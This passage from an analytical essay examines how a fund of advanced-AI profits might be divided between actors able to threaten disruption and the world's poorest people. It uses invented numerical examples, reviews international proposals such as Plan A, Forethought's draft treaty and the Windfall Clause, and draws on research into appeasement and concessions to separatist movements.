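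If the fund doubles to $200 billion and the minimums stay at $60 billion, the combined scheme gives each person in the states without leverage $233, compared with $313 under need alone. The two rules conflict less because the powerful take a smaller share of the fund. But the minimums might not stay the same. Workers who want to replace a lost wage might not ask for more when AI profits double, but a rival competing for those profits probably would. If every minimum doubled with the fund, the break-even point would stay at 57%. If the fund were only $60 billion, the minimums would use up all of it.

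The original calculation covers one year. Suppose instead that skipping the payments risks a collapse every year, and that a collapsed fund never recovers. Over ten years, the combined scheme gives each poor person without leverage a total of about $667. Dividing the fund by need alone would give them more on average only if the yearly risk is below about 16%. A risk too small to justify the payments for one year can therefore justify them over ten, provided that the payments keep preventing a collapse and the claimants do not raise their demands.

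Two further changes make little difference. The first is that poor people might dislike risk and prefer a certain $67 to a gamble on $156. But under the square-root rule from the earlier discussion of priority, someone with an income of $1,000 a year would have a break-even point of about 56%, because both payments are small compared with her income.

Errors in counting the poor may also have little effect on the break-even point. When the World Bank added a new survey from Pakistan, a nuclear-armed state, its estimate of extreme poverty in the wider region rose by 21 million people. If the nuclear-armed state in the example had 61 million poor citizens instead of 40 million, dividing the fund by need alone would give each poor person about $151, and the break-even point would again be about 56%. The state's share under need alone would rise much more, from $6.25 billion to $9.2 billion.

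### How the split moves when leverage changes

The number of poor people usually changes slowly, but the ability to threaten could change within a few years as AI improves. The next table keeps the fund at $100 billion and changes only the minimums, which are invented, like the original ones.

| What changes | Total minimums ($bn) | Left for need ($bn) | Each poor person without leverage | Break-even chance of collapse |
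|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60 | 40 | $67 | 57% |
| Workers lose their leverage | 45 | 55 | $92 | 41% |
| Rival falls behind, and its minimum drops to 10 | 35 | 65 | $108 | 31% |
| An armed group gains a minimum of 20 | 80 | 20 | $33 | 79% |
| Workers lose leverage and the armed group gains it | 65 | 35 | $58 | 63% |

Under the combined scheme, the third column goes to the poor. Under stability alone, the leader keeps it.

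#### Workers

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares advanced AI with oil. A government that lives on oil revenue depends less on its people's work and taxes, so it has less reason to invest in them. Drago and Laine think AI could have a similar effect on governments and companies, because they would no longer need most people's labour. Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue more broadly that economies and states serve human interests partly because they need human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI gradually replaced people in these roles, institutions could come to serve human interests less, without any sudden seizure of power.

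In the example, full automation would reduce the workers' minimum from $15 billion a year to zero. If this happened after four years, a leader interested only in stability would pay the workers $60 billion over ten years instead of $150 billion, and would keep the difference.

The combined scheme would not protect the workers either. They are not extremely poor, so the $15 billion would go to the poor states. This is a good result for the worst off, but it depends heavily on how need is defined. Workers who wanted protection after losing their leverage would need a more generous poverty line or a separate claim, such as compensation for their lost jobs.

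The oil comparison has limits, because Norway already had strong democratic institutions when it found oil, and its people have kept a large share of the benefits. Workers in a democracy can also vote, even when nobody needs their labour. Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026) notes that many candidates in the American elections of November 2026 campaigned against data centres, and that the Democrats won both houses of Congress and are expected to put AI regulation near the top of their agenda. It is hard to tell how many votes AI influenced, but politicians clearly thought the issue could win some.

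Local opposition can be expensive for AI companies. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a one-year delay costs a typical 100-megawatt data centre in the United States about $550 million, or 5.5% of its lifetime value. Residents who can hold up a permit for a year may therefore have more leverage than striking workers whom a company no longer needs. But this leverage would weaken once the data centres were running, and it belongs to voters in countries where companies want to build, which mostly excludes people in the 150 countries without such data centres.

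#### The rival

The rival's ability to race might decline too. Epoch AI expects the Chinese company Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as the American company Nvidia in 2026. The figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory chips. A rival with such prospects would have a lower minimum. In the example, lowering that minimum from $35 billion to $10 billion would raise the amount for each poor person without leverage from $67 to $108.

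But a rival that fell behind might turn to sabotage. Its minimum could then rise again, or it could demand a security guarantee, which the fund could not provide. The row for a declining rival is therefore the most optimistic in the table.

Other countries could gain leverage by working together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) proposes a joint frontier AI programme for mid-sized economies. These countries start far behind in compute. In October 2025, the six G7 members other than the United States together had about a third as much AI compute as China and less than a tenth as much as the United States. But they have talented people. Of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, 87 come from or work in countries other than the United States and China.

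If such a partnership gained a minimum of $10 billion, the fund would have only $30 billion left for need, or $50 for each poor person without leverage. The partnership would give its members a better alternative to a deal, which is much of the reason to form one. But unless it also increased the total gains, people outside it who could threaten nobody would receive less.

#### Weak actors with cheap weapons

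AI may make some weak actors much harder to ignore. It could make cyberattacks cheaper and might help a small group develop a biological weapon. A group with few members and no data centres could then threaten losses that once only a large state could impose.

Cheap physical weapons already offer a partial precedent. During the war between the United States and Iran, Iran's military publicly threatened AI infrastructure in the Gulf, including a data centre that OpenAI planned in the United Arab Emirates. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite an estimate that the cost of war insurance in the Gulf rose nineteen-fold, to $5 million for $100 million of cover. In their model, a prolonged war would move the Emirates from first to sixth among ten countries as a place to build data centres. This suggests that a country can impose heavy costs on AI companies without being able to build advanced AI itself,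 but it is not evidence about small groups, because Iran is a large state with an army.

In the example, an armed group with a minimum of $20 billion would halve what remains for need, leaving $33 for each poor person in the states without leverage. The leader might do better to spend on defence. If $5 billion of extra security made the attack impractical, $35 billion would be left for need, or $58 per person. Defence looks even better when there are many possible attackers, because the same security could stop several groups, while each group would want its own payment.

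Governments of poor states might also gain the new leverage, and some of the money could then reach people who need it. Suppose that governments with 100 million of the 600 million poor people acquire cheap cyberweapons and so secure a combined minimum of $20 billion. If they pass on all of it, their poor get $200 each instead of $67. That leaves $20 billion for the other 500 million, who get $40 each instead of $67. The poor still get $40 billion in total, but half of it now goes to the sixth of them whose governments can carry out an attack.

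## How a scheme's design changes with its purpose

After a fund has settled how much each country gets, most practical questions remain, including whether a president or a village receives the share, whether it comes as chips or cash, and what would make it stop. The table shows which choices suit each rationale when it is the only aim.

| Design choice | To prevent disruption | To help the worst off |
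|---|---|---|
| Recipient | Governments, armies or elites that could disrupt | Households, or the services they use |
| Form | Compute, security guarantees, vetoes, or money for rulers | Cash, or tools that poor people can use now |
| Size | At least the participation minimum | Enough to close the gap to a decent living standard |
| Conditions | Restraint that the giver can check | As few as possible |
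| Revocability | The giver wants to be able to stop, and the recipient wants the opposite | Hard to revoke |
| Timing | Before the leader becomes dominant | As soon as there is money |
| Publicity | Partly secret, if publicity would wreck the deal | Public, so that people know what they can claim |
| Who decides | Whoever has leverage | Recipients, with independent checks on need |

Proposals for ending the AI race match the stability column most closely. Plans to help the poor are vaguer, and few would reach households directly.

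### Who receives a share, and in what form

*The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) has the shortest list of recipients, the United States and China. It proposes that they merge two of their best AI companies into a single laboratory and fund it well enough to stay ahead of every other. The laboratory would build one base model and adapt it into an American and a Chinese version. Copying a model costs almost nothing, so it is easy to share. But a country also needs computing power to run the model, called "inference compute", and having 10,000 times less of it than a rival would be little better than having none. The paper therefore proposes that the two countries split the inference compute roughly equally.

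For a scheme that aims only to stop a race between two superpowers, compute works better than cash because each superpower fears coming second, not poverty. Such a scheme doesn't need a share for any third country, and Goldstein and Salib do not discuss one.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, includes more countries. In its announcement, the group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The plan is written as a story in which the United States and China agree in the late 2020s to move nearly all AI chips into data centres that both can inspect. They then raise a shared ceiling on AI capabilities step by step, and pause in the mid-2030s at roughly the level of the best human experts. The agreement gives China, which is losing the race, an enforced tie.

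Other countries join later. They follow the rules in return for data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth, but have almost no voting power. Scott Alexander, who worked on the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that including them isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI, but that it is "a nice gesture". If the scheme's purpose were fairness, the share for poor countries would be the reason for having it, and the concession to China would be optional.

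Plans based on need have different recipients. In February 2026, governments at the AI Impact Summit in India endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, a voluntary statement supporting the spread of AI's benefits and wider access to the resources for building it. At the same summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a Global Fund on AI, with a $3 billion target, to pay for skills, data and affordable computing power in developing countries.

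If that fund paid cash to the 811 million people in extreme poverty, each would get a single payment of about $3.70. Spending the money on shared compute and training could well do more good, but someone would have to check that the engineers and officials who benefited first went on to serve the poor, which direct cash makes unnecessary. Charities such as GiveDirectly already pay very poor households through their mobile phones, and a fund could do the same wherever people have phones and the government allows it.

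### How large each share should be

Goldstein and Salib's rule would split compute equally between the American and Chinese governments. Because China has about four times the population of the United States, this would provide about four times as much compute for each American as for each Chinese person. The split would still be a large concession by Washington. On the estimate given earlier, the United States has 72% of the AI compute acquired since 2022 and China has about 10%. If they pooled their shares and divided them equally, each would have about 41%.

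Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a research note with a draft treaty, proposes a more detailed division. The treaty would set up an organisation to build AGI, modelled on Intelsat, the international body that ran communications satellites. The United States would hold 52% of the equity and eight other founding members 15% between them. Countries and companies could buy another 23%. The last 10% would go to all countries "in good standing", half split equally and half by population.

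Leverage explains most of these figures. The United States gets a majority because it could otherwise dominate AI alone. The other founders either belong to its intelligence-sharing alliance or make something that chip production depends on. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but the draft leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Forethought concedes that the list of founders is unjust to most of the world's population but defends it as perhaps the only feasible list.

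The 10% share is the closest the draft comes to a payment for those without leverage, but the way it is divided favours countries with few people. Suppose the organisation earns $100 billion in a year and pays it all out, and that 150 countries with 6 billion people are in good standing. Each country gets $33 million, plus 83 cents for each resident. An island state with 100,000 people would receive about $334 per person, and a poor country with 200 million people would receive $1 per person. Equal payments to countries make sense if the aim is to win signatures, since each government signs once, but they make little sense as a response to need.

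A fund for the worst off would base each payment on how much the person lacks. If the poverty line is $3 a day, someone living on $2 a day needs $365 a year to reach it, and someone on $2.50 needs about $183. Officials would struggle to measure such small incomes, and people would have a reason to understate them. A flat payment to everyone in the poorest districts would waste some money but be much simpler to run.

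### Conditions, and the right to take a share back

A scheme that rewards states for restraint needs a way to check that they have shown it. *Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposes that the United States and its allies lead a group of states that regulate frontier AI, share its benefits and keep dangerous systems from spreading. The shared benefits would compensate members for the costs of regulation, and a state that broke the rules would risk losing access to advanced AI hardware and software. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) similarly proposes an agreement that would make a state's access to advanced chips depend on its regulation of AI at home.

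O'Keefe warns that a recipient in this exchange might leave the agreement and keep the compute and model weights it had already received. Monitored access carries less of this risk but gives the recipient little protection if the provider changes its mind. O'Keefe says the design has to empower recipients and also survive their defection, and he doesn't claim to know how to do both.

Under Forethought's draft, a country is in good standing only if it has not trained a model using more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations without permission and has not attacked a member, including by cyberattack. A poor country with no data centres meets the first condition without giving anything up, so it gets its share even though it can't threaten to race. If the scheme's only purpose were stability, that share would be wasted.

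The second condition is harder to justify to the poor. If their government launches a cyberattack, the country loses its share of the profits, so people who had no say in the attack lose their income along with the rulers who ordered it. A scheme with both aims could cut off the government and keep paying households. This works only if households are paid separately from the government from the start, because a fund cannot set up a payment system for millions of people during a crisis with their government.

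Households also need payments that last, because a parent can't plan a child's schooling around money that may stop next month. Epoch AI's *Controlling the capital after AGI* discusses letting people own some of the capital that replaced them, and switch it off if necessary, to protect them from a state that no longer needs their labour. This would deliberately give ordinary people threat capacity in order to protect a claim that doesn't depend on threats. It would also let a small group of angry owners do some damage, and a sick person living on $2 a day would probably prefer money she could spend on medicine.

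### Timing, publicity and control

A stability deal is best made while the other side can still refuse it. In a research note published by Forethought, the philosopher William MacAskill proposes a convention to govern an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI greatly speeds up technological progress. Once a panel of experts judged that this period had begun, the United States would pause frontier AI development for one month. Other countries that verifiably paused could send delegates to help draft treaties. MacAskill recommends setting the threshold for the panel's judgment early enough that threats to steal model weights, withhold equipment or even retaliate with nuclear weapons would still matter.

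Under this plan, a poor country that has never trained a frontier model has nothing to pause, and the note names the United States, China and some European countries as the ones that matter most. But the agenda would include rights to newly valuable resources in the oceans and in space, and ways to give people economic power when their labour is no longer needed. Those questions affect people in poor countries at least as much as people in rich ones.

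If a scheme's purpose is to help people in need, there is no reason to wait for an intelligence explosion before starting it. A child who is malnourished this year cannot be helped by a treaty signed after she has died. The scheme could start small and expand as AI's profits grew.

Secrecy can help a stability deal. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, President Kennedy promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey on condition that the promise stayed secret, because a public trade would have looked weak. A leader making concessions to an AI rival in return for restraint might want secrecy too. But a secret promise is easier to break, and the public cannot judge a concession it doesn't know about. A cash programme for the poor needs to be public. If villagers know that each adult should get $10 a month, they can complain when a local official gives them $6.

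Control over a scheme tends to be divided in the same way as its payments. Forethought's draft allocates votes by equity, so the United States, with 52%, could settle ordinary questions alone. A major decision would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members. The nine founders would together hold 67% of the votes, just enough to pass one without anyone else. Each founder would also have a switch to shut down the organisation's data centres, which would protect the smaller founders if the United States tried to take over. Countries that only receive payments would not have this protection.

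O'Keefe, by contrast, wants states that would receive benefits to help shape the agreement from the beginning and to choose among options including access to models, help adapting them, computing capacity, training and cash. This is partly a matter of respect and partly of competition, since China may offer technology on easier terms. But a poor government may want a prestigious data centre when its citizens would rather have the cash.

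### Whether Washington and Beijing would accept a deal

Plan A's critics doubt that the two governments it depends on would sign. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that Plan A would attract China by offering access to algorithms, time for Chinese firms to catch up and a place near the frontier. These are the concessions Washington is most likely to reject. Beijing, in turn, would object to a deal that kept a decisive American lead, which it would see as containment. Inspections can't make either set of terms acceptable, because they only reveal whether someone broke the deal.

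Plan A is unlikely to happen even by its authors' estimates. Friedman reports that individual authors put its chances at 3–15%, while Rodriguez and Cox, summarizing an interview with lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, give 5–20% for the plan or something like it. Friedman also reports that the authors see a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years, or about 6% a year if the risk were constant. That risk gives Washington good reason to avoid irreversible concessions and Beijing equally good reason to insist on them.

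Another critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, makes the opposite complaint about China. It puts the American lead in AI at about eight months and notes that China leads in many other areas, including batteries, robots and electricity generation. A rising power might not think it needed an intrusive agreement to avoid falling behind. In a reply, one of the plan's authors accepts that this would weaken China's motive for a deal but says it would strengthen America's, since the side falling behind has more reason to want one. That is true if the two sides agree on who is behind, but if each expects to win, both may refuse, as in Fearon's dispute over $100.

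The essay also points out that Plan A has no procedure for settling disagreements about which AI research to ban. In the story, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until one gives way, and practices end when a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", considers them unsafe. The same reply defends this as better than the present situation and invites more structured proposals. That is a fair defense, but a country without clout would have no more say than it has now.

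In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz lists "America would never do it" and "China would never do it" among the ten most common objections. He replies that anyone who believes either one should look for an alternative. Friedman's alternative is to start with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse. These steps would be easier to agree on but would do less to reassure a state that expected its rival to pull far ahead within a year or two.

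So far the two governments have agreed on much less. In September 2026 they agreed to hold a "super intelligence" dialogue by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, the plan was to share testing methods and create a direct channel for warnings about serious AI incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

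After Trump and Xi met, the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks mentioned this agreement. Bessent did not describe any transfer of compute, model access or money. Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*).

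Current American policy therefore tries to reduce what China could gain by racing instead of paying it not to race. Trump has also said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence. A warning channel could still prevent an accident from becoming a war, and neither side would have to give up its lead, which may be why the two governments could discuss it.

### Programmes that mix need with national advantage

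China describes its offers to developing countries in terms of fairness, and the offers also serve Chinese interests. In an opinion article for allAfrica, Elijah Mwangi, a scholar in Nairobi, describes the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which 29 countries including Kenya agreed to establish in July 2026. China has also promised 5,000 training and seminar places for people from developing countries over five years. Mwangi sees these offers as a chance for African countries to become more than consumers of foreign AI.

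The United States has a more openly commercial approach. Its AI exports programme, which Trump created by executive order in 2025, promotes packages of American chips, models and applications to foreign buyers, and the government helps arrange finance. A separate American-led framework, Pax Silica, brings together countries that matter to the AI supply chain. Israel and Qatar, neither of which is poor, joined within 48 hours of each other in January, as the Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) recounts.

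| Programme | Who receives something | What they get | What the giver may gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| WAICO | Member governments | A forum for cooperation on AI and its rules | Influence, with the headquarters in Shanghai |
| Chinese training offer | 5,000 people from developing countries | Training and seminars | Goodwill and users of its technology |
| Chinese open models | Anyone with the skills and hardware | Models they can adapt and keep | Wider use of Chinese AI |
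| American AI exports programme | Buyers in approved countries | Chips, models and applications, for a price | Sales and long-term customers |
| Pax Silica | Governments with useful technology or capital | Closer ties to American supply chains | More secure supplies |

The training places amount to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world, but open models reach further. Mwangi cites figures from Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, that put Chinese models at 41% of downloads over a year. China can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a clinic in Kenya could keep using one even if relations with Beijing soured. The clinic would still need computers, electricity and someone who could adapt the model.

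These programmes are closer to what Dennis and colleagues call strategic partnerships than to payments made mainly to stop someone from racing or rebelling. Their benefits to poor people depend on how well the giver's interests match those people's needs. The match will be closer in Lagos, which has millions of potential customers, than in a village without electricity. The New Delhi Declaration and the UN's proposed fund are closer to the fairness rationale, but they lack a comparable commercial motive, and the declaration is voluntary, so it does not oblige anyone to pay.

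### Shares for investors and pledges from companies

Some proposals allocate AI's gains regardless of who is dangerous or who is poor. Nick Bostrom's Open Global Investment model (2025) would leave AGI to companies working under ordinary law, with shares that people and governments around the world could buy. If a company's value rose tenfold, a $10,000 investment would gain $90,000 and a $10 investment would gain $90. People living on less than $3 a day could seldom invest anything.

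Wide ownership might still help keep the peace, since a government whose pension fund held shares in an American AI company would lose money by sabotaging it. But investors get the same return whether or not they could sabotage anything. Share ownership could also serve the poor if donors bought shares for them. The donors would then need a rule about which poor people to include, and would again have to choose between need and the ability to threaten as the basis for sharing.

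In 2020 O'Keefe and colleagues proposed an earlier scheme of this kind, the Windfall Clause, under which AI companies would promise to give away part of any enormous future profits. In their illustration, a company would owe nothing on annual profits below 0.1% of world output, 1% on the part between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on the part between 1% and 10%, and half of anything above that. With world output at $100 trillion, a company that made $100 billion would pay nothing, and one that made $2 trillion would pay $209 billion.

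The clause fixed what a company would give but left open who should receive it. Signing it cost little while such profits seemed remote, but would have cost investors more as those profits became plausible. No leading AI company is publicly known to have adopted it. OpenAI introduced a related arrangement in 2019, which capped its investors' returns and reserved anything above the cap for its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025 and gave the non-profit a large block of shares instead.

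More recent proposals rely less on companies' promises. Windfall Trust's *The Missing Institution* argues for a global dividend system. Governments now depend heavily on taxing workers' incomes, so their revenue could fall just as more people needed help. The dividend would be global mainly because a national tax on AI profits would not help a country with no AI companies to tax.

### Ways to serve both aims

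The first option is to keep **separate budgets** for stability payments and aid to the poor, so that a new threat no longer takes money from the poor. If the leading state pays for stability from its defence or foreign-policy budget, any increase a rival demands would come out of the leader's own money, which gives the leader a reason to question the threat. Legal separation can still fail in practice, because a government could put $10 billion into a fund for the poor and cut its ordinary foreign aid by the same amount, leaving the poor no better off. To prevent this, the rules would have to count total aid.

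A **universal dividend** pays everyone the same amount, regardless of their need or their ability to threaten. Nobody has to prove poverty, but it is an expensive way to reach the poor. A fund of $100 billion a year would give each of the world's 8.2 billion people about $12, and only about a tenth of the money would go to people in extreme poverty. About $17 billion would go to households in China, not to the government that controls the AI programme, so it might not persuade that government to show much restraint.

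Plan A's dividend is far larger. Rodriguez and Cox explain that countries in the story cap their growth by trading permits for compute, and the proceeds fund a dividend because only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37. Alexander puts the dividend at $25,000 per person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for the collapse in prices. Paying even the first amount to everyone on Earth would cost $205 trillion a year, far more than the world now produces. A dividend paid to every citizen of one rich country would reach an unemployed translator in Ohio but might not reach one in Dhaka.

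**Fixed-term payments to rivals** would stop a temporary threat from creating a permanent income. A fixed term is more credible than ending payments as soon as the rival loses its leverage, which would bring back the commitment problem. For instance, the leader could promise $35 billion a year for ten years, subject to inspections, and deposit the next two years' payments with a third country. If the leader broke the agreement, the rival would collect the $70 billion and have time to restart its programme. If inspectors found the rival cheating, the deposit would go back to the leader.

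Expiry has its own risk, because both sides may prepare to race as the date approaches. Alexander recalls that New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, expired in 2026 after years of tension over Ukraine. Friedman's proposed withdrawal periods would help, since a state that had to give a year's notice could not abandon its obligations on the last day. The two governments could also begin renewal talks well before expiry, while each still had something to lose.

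A **fixed floor for the poor** sets aside their payment before anyone bargains over the rest. A floor of $100 a year for each of the 811 million people in extreme poverty would cost about $81 billion. If the fund held $100 billion and claimants with leverage wanted $60 billion, the leader would have to add $41 billion or refuse some of their demands, because it could no longer cut grants to people who were unable to object. The floor would also need protection from the leader, perhaps through trustees in several countries who had to pay the households first, and it should rise with prices so that inflation does not erode it.

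## Whether paying those who threaten encourages more threats

If hungry people get 15 by mounting a blockade when food would cost only 5, other groups may look for something to block. Similarly, if the leader in AI pays one rival state not to race or attack, other states may decide that being able to threaten is worthwhile. The strength of this effect depends largely on what the leader pays for.

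### Four kinds of payment

A government can describe almost any payment to a rival as compensation, so it helps to ask why the recipient gets the money.

| Kind of payment | Why the recipient gets it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation | It gives up something it was entitled to | A state closes a lawful AI programme because others ask it to |
| Assurance | It fears a loss that the giver could cause | A leader guarantees a weaker state against domination |
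| Reward for cooperation | It does something useful that it could have declined | A state opens its data centres to inspectors |
| Extortion | It holds back from harm it has no right to do | A state stops threatening to wreck data centres |

A claim is extortion if it rests on the recipient's ability to do harm they have no right to do. As with the hungry protesters, we can check this by asking whether the recipient would still have a claim if they could no longer do that harm.

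If a state stops a well-supervised AI programme for designing medicines because other countries ask it to, it still has a claim to compensation, because the claim is based on what the state gives up. If it also threatens to release a dangerous model unless they pay it twice what the programme was worth, the half of the payment above the programme's value is extortion.

A state that threatens a harmless data centre has no claim to payment apart from its ability to attack. If the data centre's owner is preparing to dominate that state, Gauthier's proviso gives the state a claim to safety even if it cannot attack, and the payment is an assurance of that safety.

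*Appeasement* means making concessions to an actor to avert harm it threatens. The term is broader than extortion. For example, a leader that gives a frightened state a security guarantee only because the state might attack is appeasing it, even though the state deserves the guarantee.

The test is hard to apply when there is no agreement on what states have a right to do. No treaty forbids training a dangerous model, so a government with a reckless programme can say it is within its rights. The test also determines only what is owed. A fair payment can still encourage more such programmes, because a state could start a lawful one just to be paid for closing it.

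### Building a programme in order to sell it

If a disruptive AI programme costs 3 to build and any state with one receives 10 for stopping it, a state with no interest in AI would gain 7 by building one. Even if payment were uncertain, the state would expect to gain as long as the chance of receiving the 10 was above 30%. If five states reason this way and all get paid, the leader spends 50 and the five states waste 15 on programmes they built only to be paid for stopping them.

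Capping the budget would protect the leader but not stop the waste. If the leader divides a total of 10 equally among all claimants, three states can each spend 3 and collect 3.3. A fourth would reduce each share to 2.5, less than the cost, so it stays out. Together, the three spend 9 to collect 10.

The incentive disappears if the payment never exceeds what the programme was worth to its owner. A programme that costs 3 and would earn only 2 is a bad investment if the compensation is 2. If it would earn 5, it was worth building anyway, so a payment of 5 gives no extra reason to build it. This limit is again hard to apply because only the owner knows what the programme is worth, and the owner can exaggerate.

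Verification helps with some of this. If a convincing fake costs 1 and the payment is 10, a state will produce a fake whenever it sees more than a 10% chance of being paid. If inspectors can spot fakes, the state needs a real programme, which costs 3, and will only build one if it sees more than a 30% chance. But a state that puts its chance at 50% will now build a real programme instead of a fake one, which makes the world more dangerous. Inspectors therefore also need to find out what the programme was for. If it had customers, staff and spending plans before anyone mentioned payments, that would be fairly good evidence that the owner meant to use it.

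A cut-off date limits payment to programmes that existed before a certain day. The date must be in the past, because a future date would start a rush to build. A state that builds after the cut-off loses its 3, if the leader keeps to the rule.

The leader may not keep to the rule. Once a new programme threatens a loss of 20, paying 10 to end it will seem better than accepting the loss, even if the rule forbids payment. Latecomers can foresee this and will build if they think the chance of an exception is above 30%. Sanctions would make the rule more believable. If a state that gets no exception also loses 5 through sanctions, building is worthwhile only when the chance of an exception is above 53%.

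A cut-off is also unfair to latecomers who never meant to threaten anyone. A country that was too poor to start a programme, or that held back out of caution, gets nothing, while one that rushed ahead gets 10. (The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar cut-off and creates a double standard, discussed under legitimacy.) Applying the cut-off only to payments for ending a threat would be fairer. A latecomer that builds AI for its own hospitals, and later stops because others ask it to, has the same claim to compensation as one that started earlier.

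The leader could instead pay every country that stays out. To match the 7 that a state can gain by building a programme, it would have to offer each country at least 7, or at least 1,050 for 150 countries, which seems unaffordable. A share based on need gives states no incentive to build, since building a programme does not increase their share.

### When conceding to one challenger is sensible

The classic argument against appeasement is about reputation. Economists in the early 1980s developed it using the example of a chain store that faces a possible competitor in one town after another. The store may start a ruinous price war against the first competitor because giving way would show the rest that it is weak.

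Treisman (2004) argues in *Rational Appeasement* that this overlooks how fighting one challenger can exhaust a state and leave it unable to deter the next. In his model, a central power faces two challengers in turn, and neither challenger knows whether the central power is strong or weak. Each challenger can hand over something the central power wants or refuse. If a challenger refuses, the central power either fights or gives way.

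In an invented example, each challenger is supposed to hand over 15 to a central power. A fight costs each side 10. A strong central power that fights still collects the 15, but the first fight weakens it, so it could collect only 7.5 from a second.

| Response to the first challenger | Gain from the first | What the second challenger does | Total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight | 15 − 10 = 5 | Refuses, because a second fight would cost 10 to win 7.5 | 5 |
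| Give way | 0 | Hands over 15, because the central power can still fight | 15 |

The second challenger is deterred only if it thinks the central power is probably strong. If it puts the chance at 80%, refusing brings an 80% risk of losing 25, or an average loss of 20, which is worse than handing over 15. A weak central power can take advantage of this by giving way to the first challenger, as a strong one does, so that the second cannot tell whether it is weak or strong.

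With these figures, giving way works only if the stakes are between 10 and 40. Below 10, even a strong power would not bother to fight, and both challengers know it. Above 40, the second challenger would rather risk a fight than hand over so much. If fighting did not weaken the central power, a strong one would fight the first challenger. Giving way would then reveal weakness, and the second challenger would refuse too, as in the story of the chain store.

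Observers should therefore learn little from a concession when a fight would have been extremely damaging, since even a tough state would have conceded. Treisman gives the example of Britain, which gave way to the United States over Venezuela's border in the 1890s and later over a Central American canal and Alaska's border. The first retreat did not embolden France, which backed down when its forces met Britain's at Fashoda in Sudan in 1898. Spain under Philip IV instead fought repeatedly to protect its reputation. Its wars in Italy took money from its forces in the Netherlands, whose funding fell from 39 million florins in 1621–25 to 29 million in 1626–30, and the Dutch stepped up their attacks. Treisman says these cases illustrate his theory but do not test it.

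The theory has an important limit when applied to AI because it assumes that both challengers exist from the start and that neither can become more dangerous because it saw the other get paid. Treisman therefore explains when a concession will deter an existing challenger, but not whether one will tempt a harmless state to build a programme. He also accepts that giving way is never sensible if the challenger could use one round to destroy the state. This would rule out handing a hostile rival enough chips to gain a decisive lead.

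His argument probably fits a confrontation between great powers best. A leader that fought a trade war or a real war with one AI rival might have little left to deter others. The argument fits defence against small groups less well, because the same security measures can stop many of them.

### Evidence from separatist movements

Governments with several restless minorities face a similar choice. If they give one region self-rule, others may ask for it.

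In *Building Reputation*, Walter (2006) examined separatist movements between 1956 and 2002 and found that governments were less likely to accommodate a movement when the country had more ethnic groups and when the land that might later be disputed was more valuable. Governments would behave this way if they refused early claimants to discourage later ones. In her later book, *Reputation and Civil War*, she adds laboratory experiments with undergraduates and argues that Indonesia fought in East Timor and Aceh to warn its other minorities against trying to secede.

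The statistical finding has not held up well. Sambanis, Germann and Schädel (2018), in *SDM*, listed 464 self-determination movements and checked how governments had responded to a random sample of them. Walter's main analysis covered 86 movements and over-represented violent ones. Of the 51 movements in both datasets, Walter recorded 59% as receiving no accommodation, while Sambanis and colleagues put the figure at 4%, or 16% under a stricter definition. For example, she recorded no accommodation for the Nagas and Tripuris in India, although both had received their own states.

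When Sambanis and colleagues put their own records of accommodation into Walter's model, the link between the number of ethnic groups and refusal was no longer statistically significant. In their own sample, governments facing more ethnic groups were, if anything, less likely to refuse. They still think reputation may matter under some conditions. Citing Treisman, they suggest that governments consider whether they have the means to fight.

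This dispute is about what governments do, but we also need to know how other groups react to a concession, because a government might refuse every demand for fear of further demands that would never have come. Walter's *Information, Uncertainty, and the Decision to Secede* (2006) argues that these groups consider past concessions when deciding whether to challenge the government. The political scientist Erika Forsberg found no domino effect from concessions in the years after the Cold War.

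Bormann and Savun's *Reputation, Concessions, and Territorial Civil War* offers a way to reconcile these results. It follows 723 ethnic groups in 120 countries from 1946 to 2013 and separates concessions that governments made after fighting from those they made before any fighting. When a government granted autonomy after a war, the risk that another group would start a war over territory rose by more than 2.5 percentage points in the first year. The increase faded almost to zero over ten years and appeared only among groups that had neither autonomy nor a place in the national government. Granting a share of national power after fighting had a similar effect on these excluded groups, raising the risk by almost two percentage points.

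Concessions made before any fighting had no detectable effect on later wars. A Bodo rebel leader in India explained the logic in 1989, complaining that the government negotiated only with groups that showed their force.

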